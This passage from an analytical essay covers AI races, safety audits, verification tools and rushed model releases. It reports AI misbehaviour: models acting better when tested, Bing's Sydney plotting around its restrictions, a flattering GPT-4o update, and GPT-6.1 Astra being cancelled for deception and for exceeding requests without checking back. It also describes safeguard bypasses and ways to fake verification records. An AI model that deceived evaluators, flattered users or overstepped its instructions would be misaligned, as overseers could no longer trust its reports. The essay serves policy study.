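| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other three and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

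The monitoring in the first layer covers cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to make the measures law, but said they would carry them out regardless.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". As Duball reports, no law requires the companies to comply, and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Zuckerberg and Amodei both described it as a start. Basu contrasts this with the reaction of David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race would reduce the risks.

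The deadlines make the promises easier to check. Semafor's report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), described the December meeting as adding heft to the agreement. Whether a company has an outside auditor on January 1 is a yes-or-no question, so that promise is a verifiable claim in the sense Brundage and colleagues intended. The promise about the board committee is weaker, because the White House said only that the companies "will aim to" hold the meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report.

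These promises would give a distrustful rival only limited assurance. The auditor has to be in place a month before the minimum standards, so it may begin without settled standards to check against. The board committees could also meet before the auditors have much to tell them, since even a basic audit can take a few months. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If a company publishes no audit result in 2027, its rivals therefore have no reason to think the result was bad.

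The wording of the third layer is also a problem. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the signatories as promising assessments of whether their controls "are operating as intended". A company could pass by setting a very low standard, such as reviewing one conversation in a million for signs of misbehavior, and reliably meeting it. The regular meetings might produce a common standard high enough to prevent this, but the January deadline covers only each company's internal standards.

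Under the four layers, the reports also go to the company's own board, which can act on them. Other companies can see that a rival has hired an auditor, but they won't necessarily learn what the auditor finds. Of a rival's three possible worries, the accord therefore addresses carelessness a little, and bad intentions and speed hardly at all.

### Who counts as independent

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a more basic gap because it does not define who is qualified to make the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both meet the accord's terms with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the largest risks. Readers could mistake a favorable report on a few controls for an endorsement of the whole system.

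Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties before starting, explain their methods, accept review by other professionals and state clearly what they did not examine. Auditors also need enough evidence and the freedom to report unfavorable findings even when the developer disputes them. Some audits will need specialists in both company controls and AI model behavior, because an auditor may know a lot about one and little about the other.

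Schellman, the company Desai runs, sells AI audits, and strict accreditation requirements would probably bring it customers and keep out some competitors. The gap is still real, and anyone can confirm it by reading the accord. Desai's commercial interest matters more when judging the remedy, because a rule written around the auditing profession could exclude experts in universities or government institutes who might be better at testing models than an accredited firm. Desai does acknowledge that assessments could become too expensive for small developers.

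A rival may doubt an auditor that depends on the developer for its next contract, even under strict conflict-of-interest rules. An auditor chosen by lot, or paid from a fund to which every signatory contributes, would have less reason to please any one of them. Rivals could also have the right to veto an auditor they did not trust. In the two-developer game, each change would help by lowering *q*, the share of careless companies that pass.

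### Audits without a speed limit

Even a perfectly honest safety audit would not limit how fast developers go. Gan finds that, for this reason, the accord does not slow the race in his model. Audits can reduce risk by making companies put more effort into safety, but each company still gains just as much from arriving early. In Gan's main example, the risk of catastrophe stayed above 50 percent even when every developer quintupled the share of its computing power used for safety.

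Trust in a rival's precautions could help more in the two-developer game, where a developer may cut corners simply because it expects its rival to. That fear doesn't arise in Gan's model, where developers' safety effort is fixed and they choose only their speed. An audit can therefore ease a race in which developers mostly fear one another's carelessness, but it will help much less when they are racing mainly for the prize.

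Auditors would have more influence if their findings could stop development. The AI Futures Project, whose example supplied several of Gan's inputs, imagined a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government sets a maximum. It estimated that this would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan represents the regime as a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause has this effect. The model therefore adds no independent support for the figure. Under such a regime, a developer would have to believe that the assessors could estimate the risk and that the government would enforce the limit on everyone, but it would not have to trust its rivals to be careful or to hold back by choice.

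## Technical means of checking a rival's claims

An audit reassures only rivals who trust the auditor, so researchers are building tools that would let a developer or a state check a rival's claims against physical and mathematical evidence without learning the rival's secrets. Brundage and colleagues listed many of these tools in their 2020 report. Most of them can show how much computing power a developer used or which model it tested, but none can show directly that a model is aligned.

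### Checking a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a scheme for checking how a developer trained its models. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) It relies on *hashes*, short codes computed from a file. Any change to the file changes its hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. A developer can therefore hand over a hash now and prove later that it has not altered the file. The scheme has six steps:

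1. **Registering chips.** Governments track each advanced AI chip from the factory to its owner. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips.
2. **Taking snapshots.** At random moments, software built into the chip copies the part of the model in its memory. The developer stores the copy, and the chip stores its hash.
3. **Keeping a record.** The developer records the training data in order, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the model. It gives the inspector only hashes of this record.
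4. **Inspecting chips.** The inspector picks chips at random, looks for tampering and reads the stored hashes. The developer must produce a training record that explains each snapshot.
5. **Re-running samples.** Both sides use a cluster of computers that they trust and that has no connection to the outside. The inspector picks a few short segments of the training, repeats each one from its starting version and compares the result with the next recorded version. The two only have to match approximately, because small hardware errors make exact repetition impossible.
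6. **Checking the rules.** Programs in the same cluster test whether the training complied with what the parties had agreed, such as a limit on computing power, a ban on certain data or a maximum score on a test of dangerous abilities.

If every step works, the inspector learns what training took place on the registered chips without seeing the data or the model. The re-run is the weakest step. Researchers have fooled earlier versions of it with fake records, and a state hiding a forbidden model might use as much computing power to fake the records as to train the model. Shavit suggests that chips log a hash of the data and settings before training starts, when nobody can know what the snapshots will contain. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret. But finding an efficient and provably secure method remained an open problem.

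The number of inspections looks manageable for large training runs. Suppose the world has ten million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, and someone carries out a forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, which takes about 1,270 chips. For a 90 percent chance of picking at least one chip that holds an incriminating snapshot, inspectors have to check about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. At 1,000 chips each per year, that takes 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021.

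### Secure hardware

Better-protected chips could replace some of these visits. *Secure boot* prevents a chip from running unapproved system software. *Confidential computing* lets two parties run an agreed program on data that each keeps hidden from the other. The chip then signs the result with a secret key. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that uses this technology to run safety benchmarks on Llama-3.1, an openly available model from Meta. The signature proves a particular model's score on a particular test without revealing the model or the test questions.

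*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study of how states could check one another, reports that the UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic. But the signature is only as trustworthy as the chip, and Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in its own and AMD's technologies of this type in 2024. Owners usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

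### Measuring computing power from outside

Separate devices avoid this problem, because inspectors can attach them to chips they don't trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that sits on every cable between a data center and the outside world and hashes everything that passes. Later, an inspector picks some of the hashes, and the developer has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation. If a developer misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching it. The device also rewrites parts of each message and adjusts the message's timing, since a developer could hide information in either.

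This would prove that the declared work accounts for the traffic. A developer could still secretly train a model inside the data center, but would find it hard to get the model out.

Electrical measurements can reveal hidden training. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. A program learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or answering requests, then flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

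These results are impressive, but they come from one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters. The method can also fail without warning. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector records what normal work looks like, the program may learn to treat training as normal. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies whether an inspector could instead detect undeclared training from the power use of a whole facility.

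A simpler approach, which Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, is for companies to log every chip-hour by type of work and publish the totals. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to evade them.

### Proofs about models and answers

A developer can also prove a test result mathematically. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) uses cryptographic proofs that show a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. The proof establishes that the developer has a model that achieves the stated score. It also includes a hash of the model's parameters, so customers can check that the model answering their questions is the one that was tested. The system does reveal the model's general design. Shavit judged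 in 2023 that cryptographic methods were far too inefficient for checking the training of the largest models.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a less demanding method, in which a checker runs the stated model on the same question, with the same source of randomness, and compares the answers. This reveals whether a company has substituted another model or changed how it runs the stated one. The checker needs a copy of the model, so if the model is secret, the comparison has to take place in a facility both sides trust. *DiFR* had not yet tested the method with speculative decoding, a common way to make language models answer faster.

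### What no instrument shows

The table applies these tools, assuming that they work as intended, to things a rival might do.

| What the rival does | Would the checks reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Trains a secret model on registered chips | Yes, through snapshots or power readings |
| Trains a secret model on unregistered chips | Only if someone finds the site |
| Skips an agreed safety step in training | Yes, from the training record |
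| Replaces the model after it passes a test | Yes, by comparing hashes or repeating its answers |
| Takes every agreed step, but ends up with a misaligned model that passes the tests | No |

A low alignment tax makes it easier to comply honestly, but it can make compliance harder to verify. A developer that skipped a step as small as InstructGPT's training, which took under 2 percent of GPT-3's computing power, would use almost the same chips, electricity and chip-hours as one that didn't, and the difference would fall within Dean and Larsen's 6 percent error. If alignment doubled the computing power needed, inspectors could at least see whether a developer had used it.

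A training record is more informative than a power meter because it contains the data and code. It can show that a developer used an agreed safety method, which would ease a rival's fear of carelessness. If everyone knew that the method reliably produced aligned systems, proof that a developer had used it would be almost as good as proof of alignment. Better verification therefore depends mostly on progress in alignment science. Without such a method, a rival has to rely on tests, and a model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in peralice's small experiment. Even with a flawless cryptographic proof of a test result, the rival would not know how the model behaves outside the test.

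Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even if inspectors can confirm that a model stayed below a computing limit or a test score, someone still has to work out whether that makes it safe. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, adds in its *Summary* (2026) that AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, which remains a problem even if inspectors can identify the right model and keep it secure. Its longer report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), uses limits on training computation as a stand-in for safety.

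A rule about the pace of development is easier to verify because the parties have agreed to limit computing power itself. In Dean and Larsen's example, research on new capabilities takes 66 percent of a company's computing power without a slowdown and 20 percent with one. An error of 6 percentage points would not hide that difference. But Gan's ideal common rule allows only 0.06 percent, and an auditor with the same margin of error could not distinguish full compliance from a hundred times the permitted research.

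### The comparison with arms control

Under the START treaties, Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in exchange for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits. Inspectors could count missiles, but nuclear fuel is harder to check because the same kinds of centrifuge can make uranium for power stations or for bombs. Inspectors can still weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, which is much higher in bomb material than in ordinary reactor fuel.

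AI inspectors can count chips and estimate how long they ran. But they have no equivalent of the enrichment measurement, because an aligned model and a misaligned one can come from the same chips running for the same number of hours, and their files can be the same size. Shavit similarly argues that training a model for social benefit requires the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in code and data. Cankaya and colleagues also consider computing power much more *dual-use* (useful for both peaceful and dangerous purposes) than nuclear material.

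AI models are also easier to copy than missiles. Shavit concedes that once someone has trained a forbidden model, others can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer chips, so inspectors have to find the training before the model spreads. Unlike a missile, a model may behave differently when an inspector is watching.

### How ready the tools are

By late 2026 researchers had tried several of these tools on real hardware, but nobody had used them to enforce an agreement between rivals. Baker and colleagues describe six possible layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They designed each layer so that it could in principle verify an agreement alone and catch what the others miss. The last three depend on people and could start soonest, but how well they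 work depends on whether insiders talk. A determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

Estimates of when states could verify each other's claims are vague. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, estimates that states could verify rules on data centers "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special hardware and build a data center that both sides had checked. Nine months later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the tools treaties need most, including meters inside chips and proofs of how a developer trained a model, were still in research and development.

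Some trials are under way. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes the engineering firm's pilot, which combines network taps with the *DiFR* method on a rack of H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, has equipped racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team that tries to defeat the checks and publishes its results, including failures. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of their network device in a few months, with relatively little spending on parts.

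A demonstration is much easier to build than a system that rival states would trust. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, which Cankaya wrote after a workshop of about 40 people, describes the field as tiny and short of money and skilled people, with almost no treaty-oriented work in China. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a December 2026 survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools are not ready to deploy. If states agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centers down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Working tools would let them turn the data centers back on for permitted uses.

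Verification also adds its own overhead, and Shavit notes that developers would accept 1 percent of their training budget much more easily than 20 percent. If the alignment tax is 1 percent and the overhead of proving compliance is 20 percent, a developer spends far more on convincing its rivals than on making its system safe, and lowering the alignment tax further would save it very little.

### Three objections

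**Hidden sites.** A developer can cheat by using chips that inspectors don't know about. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. If all of them were as fast as an H100 and ran at full speed, they could do more than 100 times as much computation in a month as the forbidden run in Shavit's example.

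Defenders of verification reply that few factories make these chips, so states can track new ones from the start. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes one way to check a chip's location by measuring how long it takes to respond to servers in known places. Governments could use such checks to enforce export controls now and gain experience for a later AI agreement. But the checks only detect violations, which someone still has to act on. The reply is also much weaker for chips already in unknown hands, though these will matter less as newer chips get faster.

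**Algorithmic progress.** Better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computing power, which makes the training harder to detect. If the forbidden training run in Shavit's example needed a tenth as much computation, inspectors would have to check about ten times as many chips, which would take about 2,300 people instead of 232. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot keep a given capability out of reach forever. They want inspectors to focus on the most advanced systems, so that others have time to prepare defenses before the same abilities spread. States could gain more time by limiting chip production, though this would have serious drawbacks. These measures address the problem for an agreement meant to buy time, but not for a permanent one.

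Equipment used to check a rival's claims could also be used to steal its secrets. Baker and colleagues warn that either side might hide functions for espionage or sabotage in a sensor or network tap. They propose simple, public designs that both sides examine, with randomly chosen devices taken apart for inspection. Cankaya and colleagues describe a design in which the inspector receives only hashes and the developer can read a copy of everything sent. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

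Checking a rival's claims without exposing its secrets is most plausible for questions with short answers, such as whether a training run exceeded a limit. A trusted cluster can return "pass" or "fail" and reveal almost nothing else. Judging alignment is more like an investigation, in which one strange result leads an evaluator to ask new questions and examine the model more closely. Baker and colleagues think people or AI systems might do this inside a secure facility, but that using people would make secrets harder to keep. Developers may therefore accept checks on their computing power long before they give rivals' inspectors the access needed to investigate alignment.

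## Rushed release

A developer can prove how it trained and tested a model and still release it too soon, because when to release a model is a separate choice from how to build it. A company may have a cheap, effective safeguard and launch its product before applying the safeguard, tuning it or testing it in the setting where customers will use the product.

Waiting can be expensive even for a company without rivals. If a product earns $10 million a day, a safeguard that uses up 1 percent of that revenue costs $100,000 a day. If the safeguard also delays the launch by six weeks for tuning, and the company never recovers the lost sales, the delay costs $420 million, as much as eleven and a half years of the running cost.

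### A fault that a user had already reported

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its search engine Bing that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* says early users found that the chatbot argued with them, plotted ways around its restrictions and urged a *New York Times* columnist to leave his marriage. It also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against launching without further training.

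Microsoft had another warning on November 23, 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, when a user in India wrote on its support forum that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm the exchange, but Microsoft acknowledged that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet summarizing a *New Yorker* investigation, adds that the Indian trial bypassed a safety board that the two companies had set up to review systems before release.

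Microsoft's first remedy was to limit people to 5 exchanges per conversation and 50 a day, because the model misbehaved in long conversations. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reports that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 exchanges. The limit therefore took little away from users, and Microsoft could have imposed it at launch. But it only kept users out of the conversations in which the model misbehaved, whereas the extra training that OpenAI wanted would have taken time.

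Microsoft was open about its rivalry with Google. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance" (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*).

### A date set before the tests

In spring 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o. Three people familiar with the matter told *The Washington Post*, in a story carried by the Sun Journal, that some safety staff felt pressured to rush through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. OpenAI had invited employees to the launch party before the testing began, and testers completed the tests in one week.

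A member of the testing team said that a week was enough to complete the tests but admitted that the timing was "squeezed". OpenAI said it had not cut corners. The team had rehearsed and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the team found anything alarming, OpenAI planned to launch an earlier version that the team had already tested.

The fallback was a sensible way to keep a launch date without releasing a model that had failed its tests, but it protected only against faults that one week of testing could find. Staff expected GPT-4o to pass, and no catastrophe followed. OpenAI was already spending freely on the tests, but the testers didn't have enough time. GPT-4o came out on May 13, the day before its rival Google's annual developer conference. The timing looks deliberate, but nobody quoted in the story explained why OpenAI's leaders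 had picked that date.

An update to the same model a year later went wrong in a different way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery. The updated model told people what they wanted to hear, including when they were angry or about to do something impulsive.

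Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The company overruled the testers. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, saw the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday.

OpenAI needed a test for flattery, which it has since promised to add, and a rule that let testers' doubts block a launch. Both cost little compared with training a model. Another month of the same tests would probably not have helped. OpenAI's account of the release does not mention a competitor.

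### Late reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. At an international summit in Seoul the year before, it had promised to publish such information. When Fortune (2025) asked in April, Google said that it had tested the model before release and that the report was "forthcoming". If so, Google only had to write and approve the document, and no advance in alignment would have made that faster. No users are known to have been harmed by the delay, but for some weeks outsiders had to take Google's word for the tests.

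In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI blamed a faulty change to the bot's instructions that had been live for 16 hours. A day after the worst posts, xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, but didn't publish a safety report for it until August. Someone might have caught the faulty change in an afternoon by reading the new instructions and trying them on a few hostile posts.

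### Mythos and Fable

The best-documented release of 2026 began with restraint. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not put it on sale. Instead, it gave access to a consortium called Project Glasswing, whose members would use the model to repair existing software before attackers had a comparable one. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling.

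Anthropic gave up sales while competing with OpenAI for the same customers. But the head start for defenders was short. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the capabilities of Anthropic's model by early May.

On June 9, Anthropic released a newer model of the same class in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners, and Claude Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, went to everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the timetable:

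- **The month before launch:** Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on the safeguards.
- **June 12:** The US government imposed export controls on both models, after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.
- **June 30:** The government lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time.
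- **July 1:** Fable 5 returned.

Anthropic maintains that the bypass was minor because every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration of an attack. The company is defending its own product, though it reports that government testers also found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Three more weeks of outside testing before June 9 might have caught this bypass, but Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to protect any model against every bypass.

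The filters also show how a release date can determine the size of the tax. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless because it wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available. A crude filter with a wide margin can be ready long before a precise one. The new filter raised even more false alarms, during routine coding. With a few more months, Anthropic might have offered the same protection with less inconvenience to customers, as it did when it refined its weapons filters over a year. So a developer in a hurry may face a higher tax than one that waits, and a high tax at launch is not always evidence that a high tax is unavoidable.

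### Other models held back

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had said days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and that both companies were preparing to go public.

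The delay was short, and OpenAI launched Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model had reached the critical level and describes stronger protections against harmful hacking. Selected organizations got access first, and paying customers were to follow within days, but only a small group of trusted testers could use the model's strongest hacking abilities.

At the end of that month OpenAI canceled a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. This is unusually clear evidence that a company in a close race will give up a product over alignment. The decision would have been harder for a company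 with nothing new to sell, but OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

Sometimes a government imposes the wait. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government asked for time to assess it, then released it to the public on July 9. The government had intervened with Anthropic's models a month earlier, so neither company could count on gaining much by refusing to wait.

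Decisions about release may become harder. Mills (2026) describes fears among staff at both companies in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some of their models are too powerful ever to release. If nobody knows how to make such a model safe, a developer that holds it back cannot tell its investors how long the wait will be.

### How much rivals had to do with it

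Altman supplied the most direct evidence that competition changes release dates. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek published an impressive model, he said OpenAI would move up some of its releases (Fortune, 2025). He did not say that OpenAI would drop any tests to do it.

A case from February 2026 comes closer to linking the two. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex to help regain its lead in AI coding, and a watchdog group alleged that the release broke the company's safety commitments and possibly California's new AI safety law. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. Even if the watchdog is right, the breach might have come from a careless reading of the rules rather than haste.

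Nobody can observe how a launch would have gone without rivals. A company with no competitors would still want revenue sooner, and its managers would still set deadlines. OpenAI released the flattering update because users liked it, and a monopolist might have done the same. Rivalry could also have made some launches safer. OpenAI may have canceled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because a deceptive model would have driven customers to Anthropic.

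The cases are also a biased sample. Reporters investigate launches that go wrong, and companies announce the delays that make them look responsible. A hurried launch that caused no trouble, or an unannounced two-week delay, usually leaves no public trace. The known cases show that developers sometimes release products before their safeguards are ready, but not how often that happens or how much of it a truce between developers would prevent.

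### The defense of early release

Some developers argue that releasing early is a safety measure. The Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi said in February 2023 that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab" (quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*). Real users try things that testers never think of. If a company exposes its models to the public gradually, it should find their faults while the models are still weak and the audience is small.

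The number of users matters because companies take time to react to faults. Suppose a fault appears once in a million conversations, and the company needs two days after the first case to notice it and withdraw the model. If the model handles 100 million conversations a day, about 200 more people run into the fault in those two days. In a trial with 100,000 conversations a day, the expected number is 0.2.

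But the small trial must run for a month to have a 95 percent chance of encountering the fault at least once, and a three-day trial has only a 26 percent chance. Gradual release therefore has its own time-to-deployment tax, and a company that rushes from one stage to the next loses most of the benefit.

The sycophantic update partly supports the argument, since OpenAI spotted the fault two days after finishing the rollout and could undo it. But the company had already run a small trial, and the results favored the update because people enjoyed the flattery. Users are more likely to reveal faults that annoy them than faults they like.

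Bing is a worse example for the defense. A user in the Indian trial reported the chatbot's behavior, and Microsoft launched it anyway. Axios' *Big tech companies trip in race to take AI mainstream* (2024) also traced later stumbles by Microsoft and Google to known flaws. Releasing a product teaches a company little about a fault it already knows. Microsoft did delay one of those products, a feature called Recall, over privacy and security concerns before releasing it broadly.

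The argument is strongest for faults that are visible, mild and reversible. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, but no company can take back a biological weapon that its model helped someone build, or recall a model once strangers have downloaded its parameters. For these dangers, Project Glasswing is a better pattern than a public preview, because the first users are chosen to repair the damage the model could do. This pattern also needs a long enough gap between stages. Anthropic left about two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, while OpenAI planned to leave only days between releasing Astra to its first users and releasing it to paying customers.

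## Harms of racing when alignment costs nothing

Several of the launches that went wrong between 2023 and 2026 involved systems that did things their developers didn't want. Suppose all developers could align any system with their wishes, instantly and for free, and know that they had succeeded. AI systems would never turn against the people who built them, but they could still make mistakes, and they would do terrible things if their owners wanted them to.

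Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, divide the dangers of AI into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, which come from AI's effects on economies, politics and society. A zero alignment tax removes only the misalignment risks. Grey and Segerie treat racing separately, as a factor that makes all three kinds of danger more likely and more severe. One can judge how much racing adds by imagining the same technology arriving without a race, perhaps because developers have agreed to move more slowly. If a harm would be just as great in that case, it comes from powerful AI itself, and such an agreement would not prevent it.

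*The Manhattan Trap*, a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, analyzes a race to *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, the paper concludes that such a race would increase the risks of war between great powers, loss of control over AI and damage to liberal democracy. Alignment that costs nothing would remove only the risk of losing control.

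### Misuse by people the AI obeys

In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members had limited expertise, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that a similar group with an AI adviser could do far more damage, for example with an engineered disease. They also expect AI to help small groups attack power grids and water systems. Defenders are at a disadvantage there because the software can go unrepaired for years if its operators can't shut it down or the company that wrote it no longer exists.

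Nearly all of this danger comes from powerful AI itself. A cult with an obedient AI expert is a threat whether or not the company that built the expert had a competitor. Racing adds to the threat by giving defenders less time. The head start that Anthropic gave defenders with Claude Mythos Preview lasted about a month. If a power company needs 18 months to repair a flaw, a one-month head start leaves it exposed for 17 months. A truce that gave it a year's head start would cut that to six months. Hendrycks and colleagues note that security measures compete with productivity, so a developer in a hurry may also neglect protection against theft.

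A zero alignment tax would help a responsible developer, whose model could refuse every dangerous request and no harmless one. But if the alignment method also worked for people who steal or download a model, they could use it to remove those refusals just as easily. They would also no longer have to worry that the AI might ruin their plan by pursuing its own aims.

### Seizing power

Even a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and officials, and any of them can refuse an order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a limit on every government. If a government does too much harm to the people it recruits its security forces from, those forces can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. AI could take over the work of these forces, and Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems, "if successfully controlled", do not build up power of their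 own or defy authority out of conviction.

Free alignment makes the danger of a coup worse, because a machine army is useful to a would-be dictator only if it obeys. Suppose a president values an ordinary term in office at 6, absolute power at 10 and a disaster that kills everyone at 0. If the machines have a 50% chance of causing that disaster, seizing power has an expected value of 5, so the president is better off staying within the law. If free alignment removes that risk, the expected value rises to 10, leaving aside the other ways a coup can fail.

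It is less obvious that racing makes a seizure of power more likely. A lone developer with no rivals could attempt one more easily than any of five close competitors. The danger from racing is greatest if a small lead can suddenly become a large one. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the philosopher's views, explains how this might happen. When progress is steady, a company that is a year behind stays about a year behind. If AI begins to improve itself, the first company to reach that point could end up effectively many years ahead. At ten times the usual speed, a six-month head start amounts to five years of ordinary progress. Developers could prevent such a gap by agreeing on a pace.

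Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a gap like this would give one state a *strategic monopoly*, enough power to decide the fate of all the others, and perhaps lead to an "unshakable totalitarian regime". An article in Lawfare argues that competition in AI has no finish line. If so, rivals would eventually catch up, but a government with only a one-year lead might have time to abolish elections.

Rivalry between states also affects how carefully they adopt these systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that keep people in charge of defense to fall behind those that give more power to AI. A government may therefore rush to automate its army before anyone has settled which orders the machines should refuse. Although the technology itself makes an army without soldiers possible, racing causes the rush to adopt it.

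### Attacks on the leader

A state that is losing the race may attack the leader while it still can. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it has a reason to do so whether or not the leader's AI is aligned, because a leader that lost control of a powerful AI would endanger everyone, and one that kept control would still endanger its rivals. Preventive attacks have been considered before. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program.

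An attack on the leader could begin with spying and escalate to secret sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training data. Open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply might follow, then missiles, then a wider war. The leader could not easily protect itself, since burying a data center would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and saboteurs could strike during construction.

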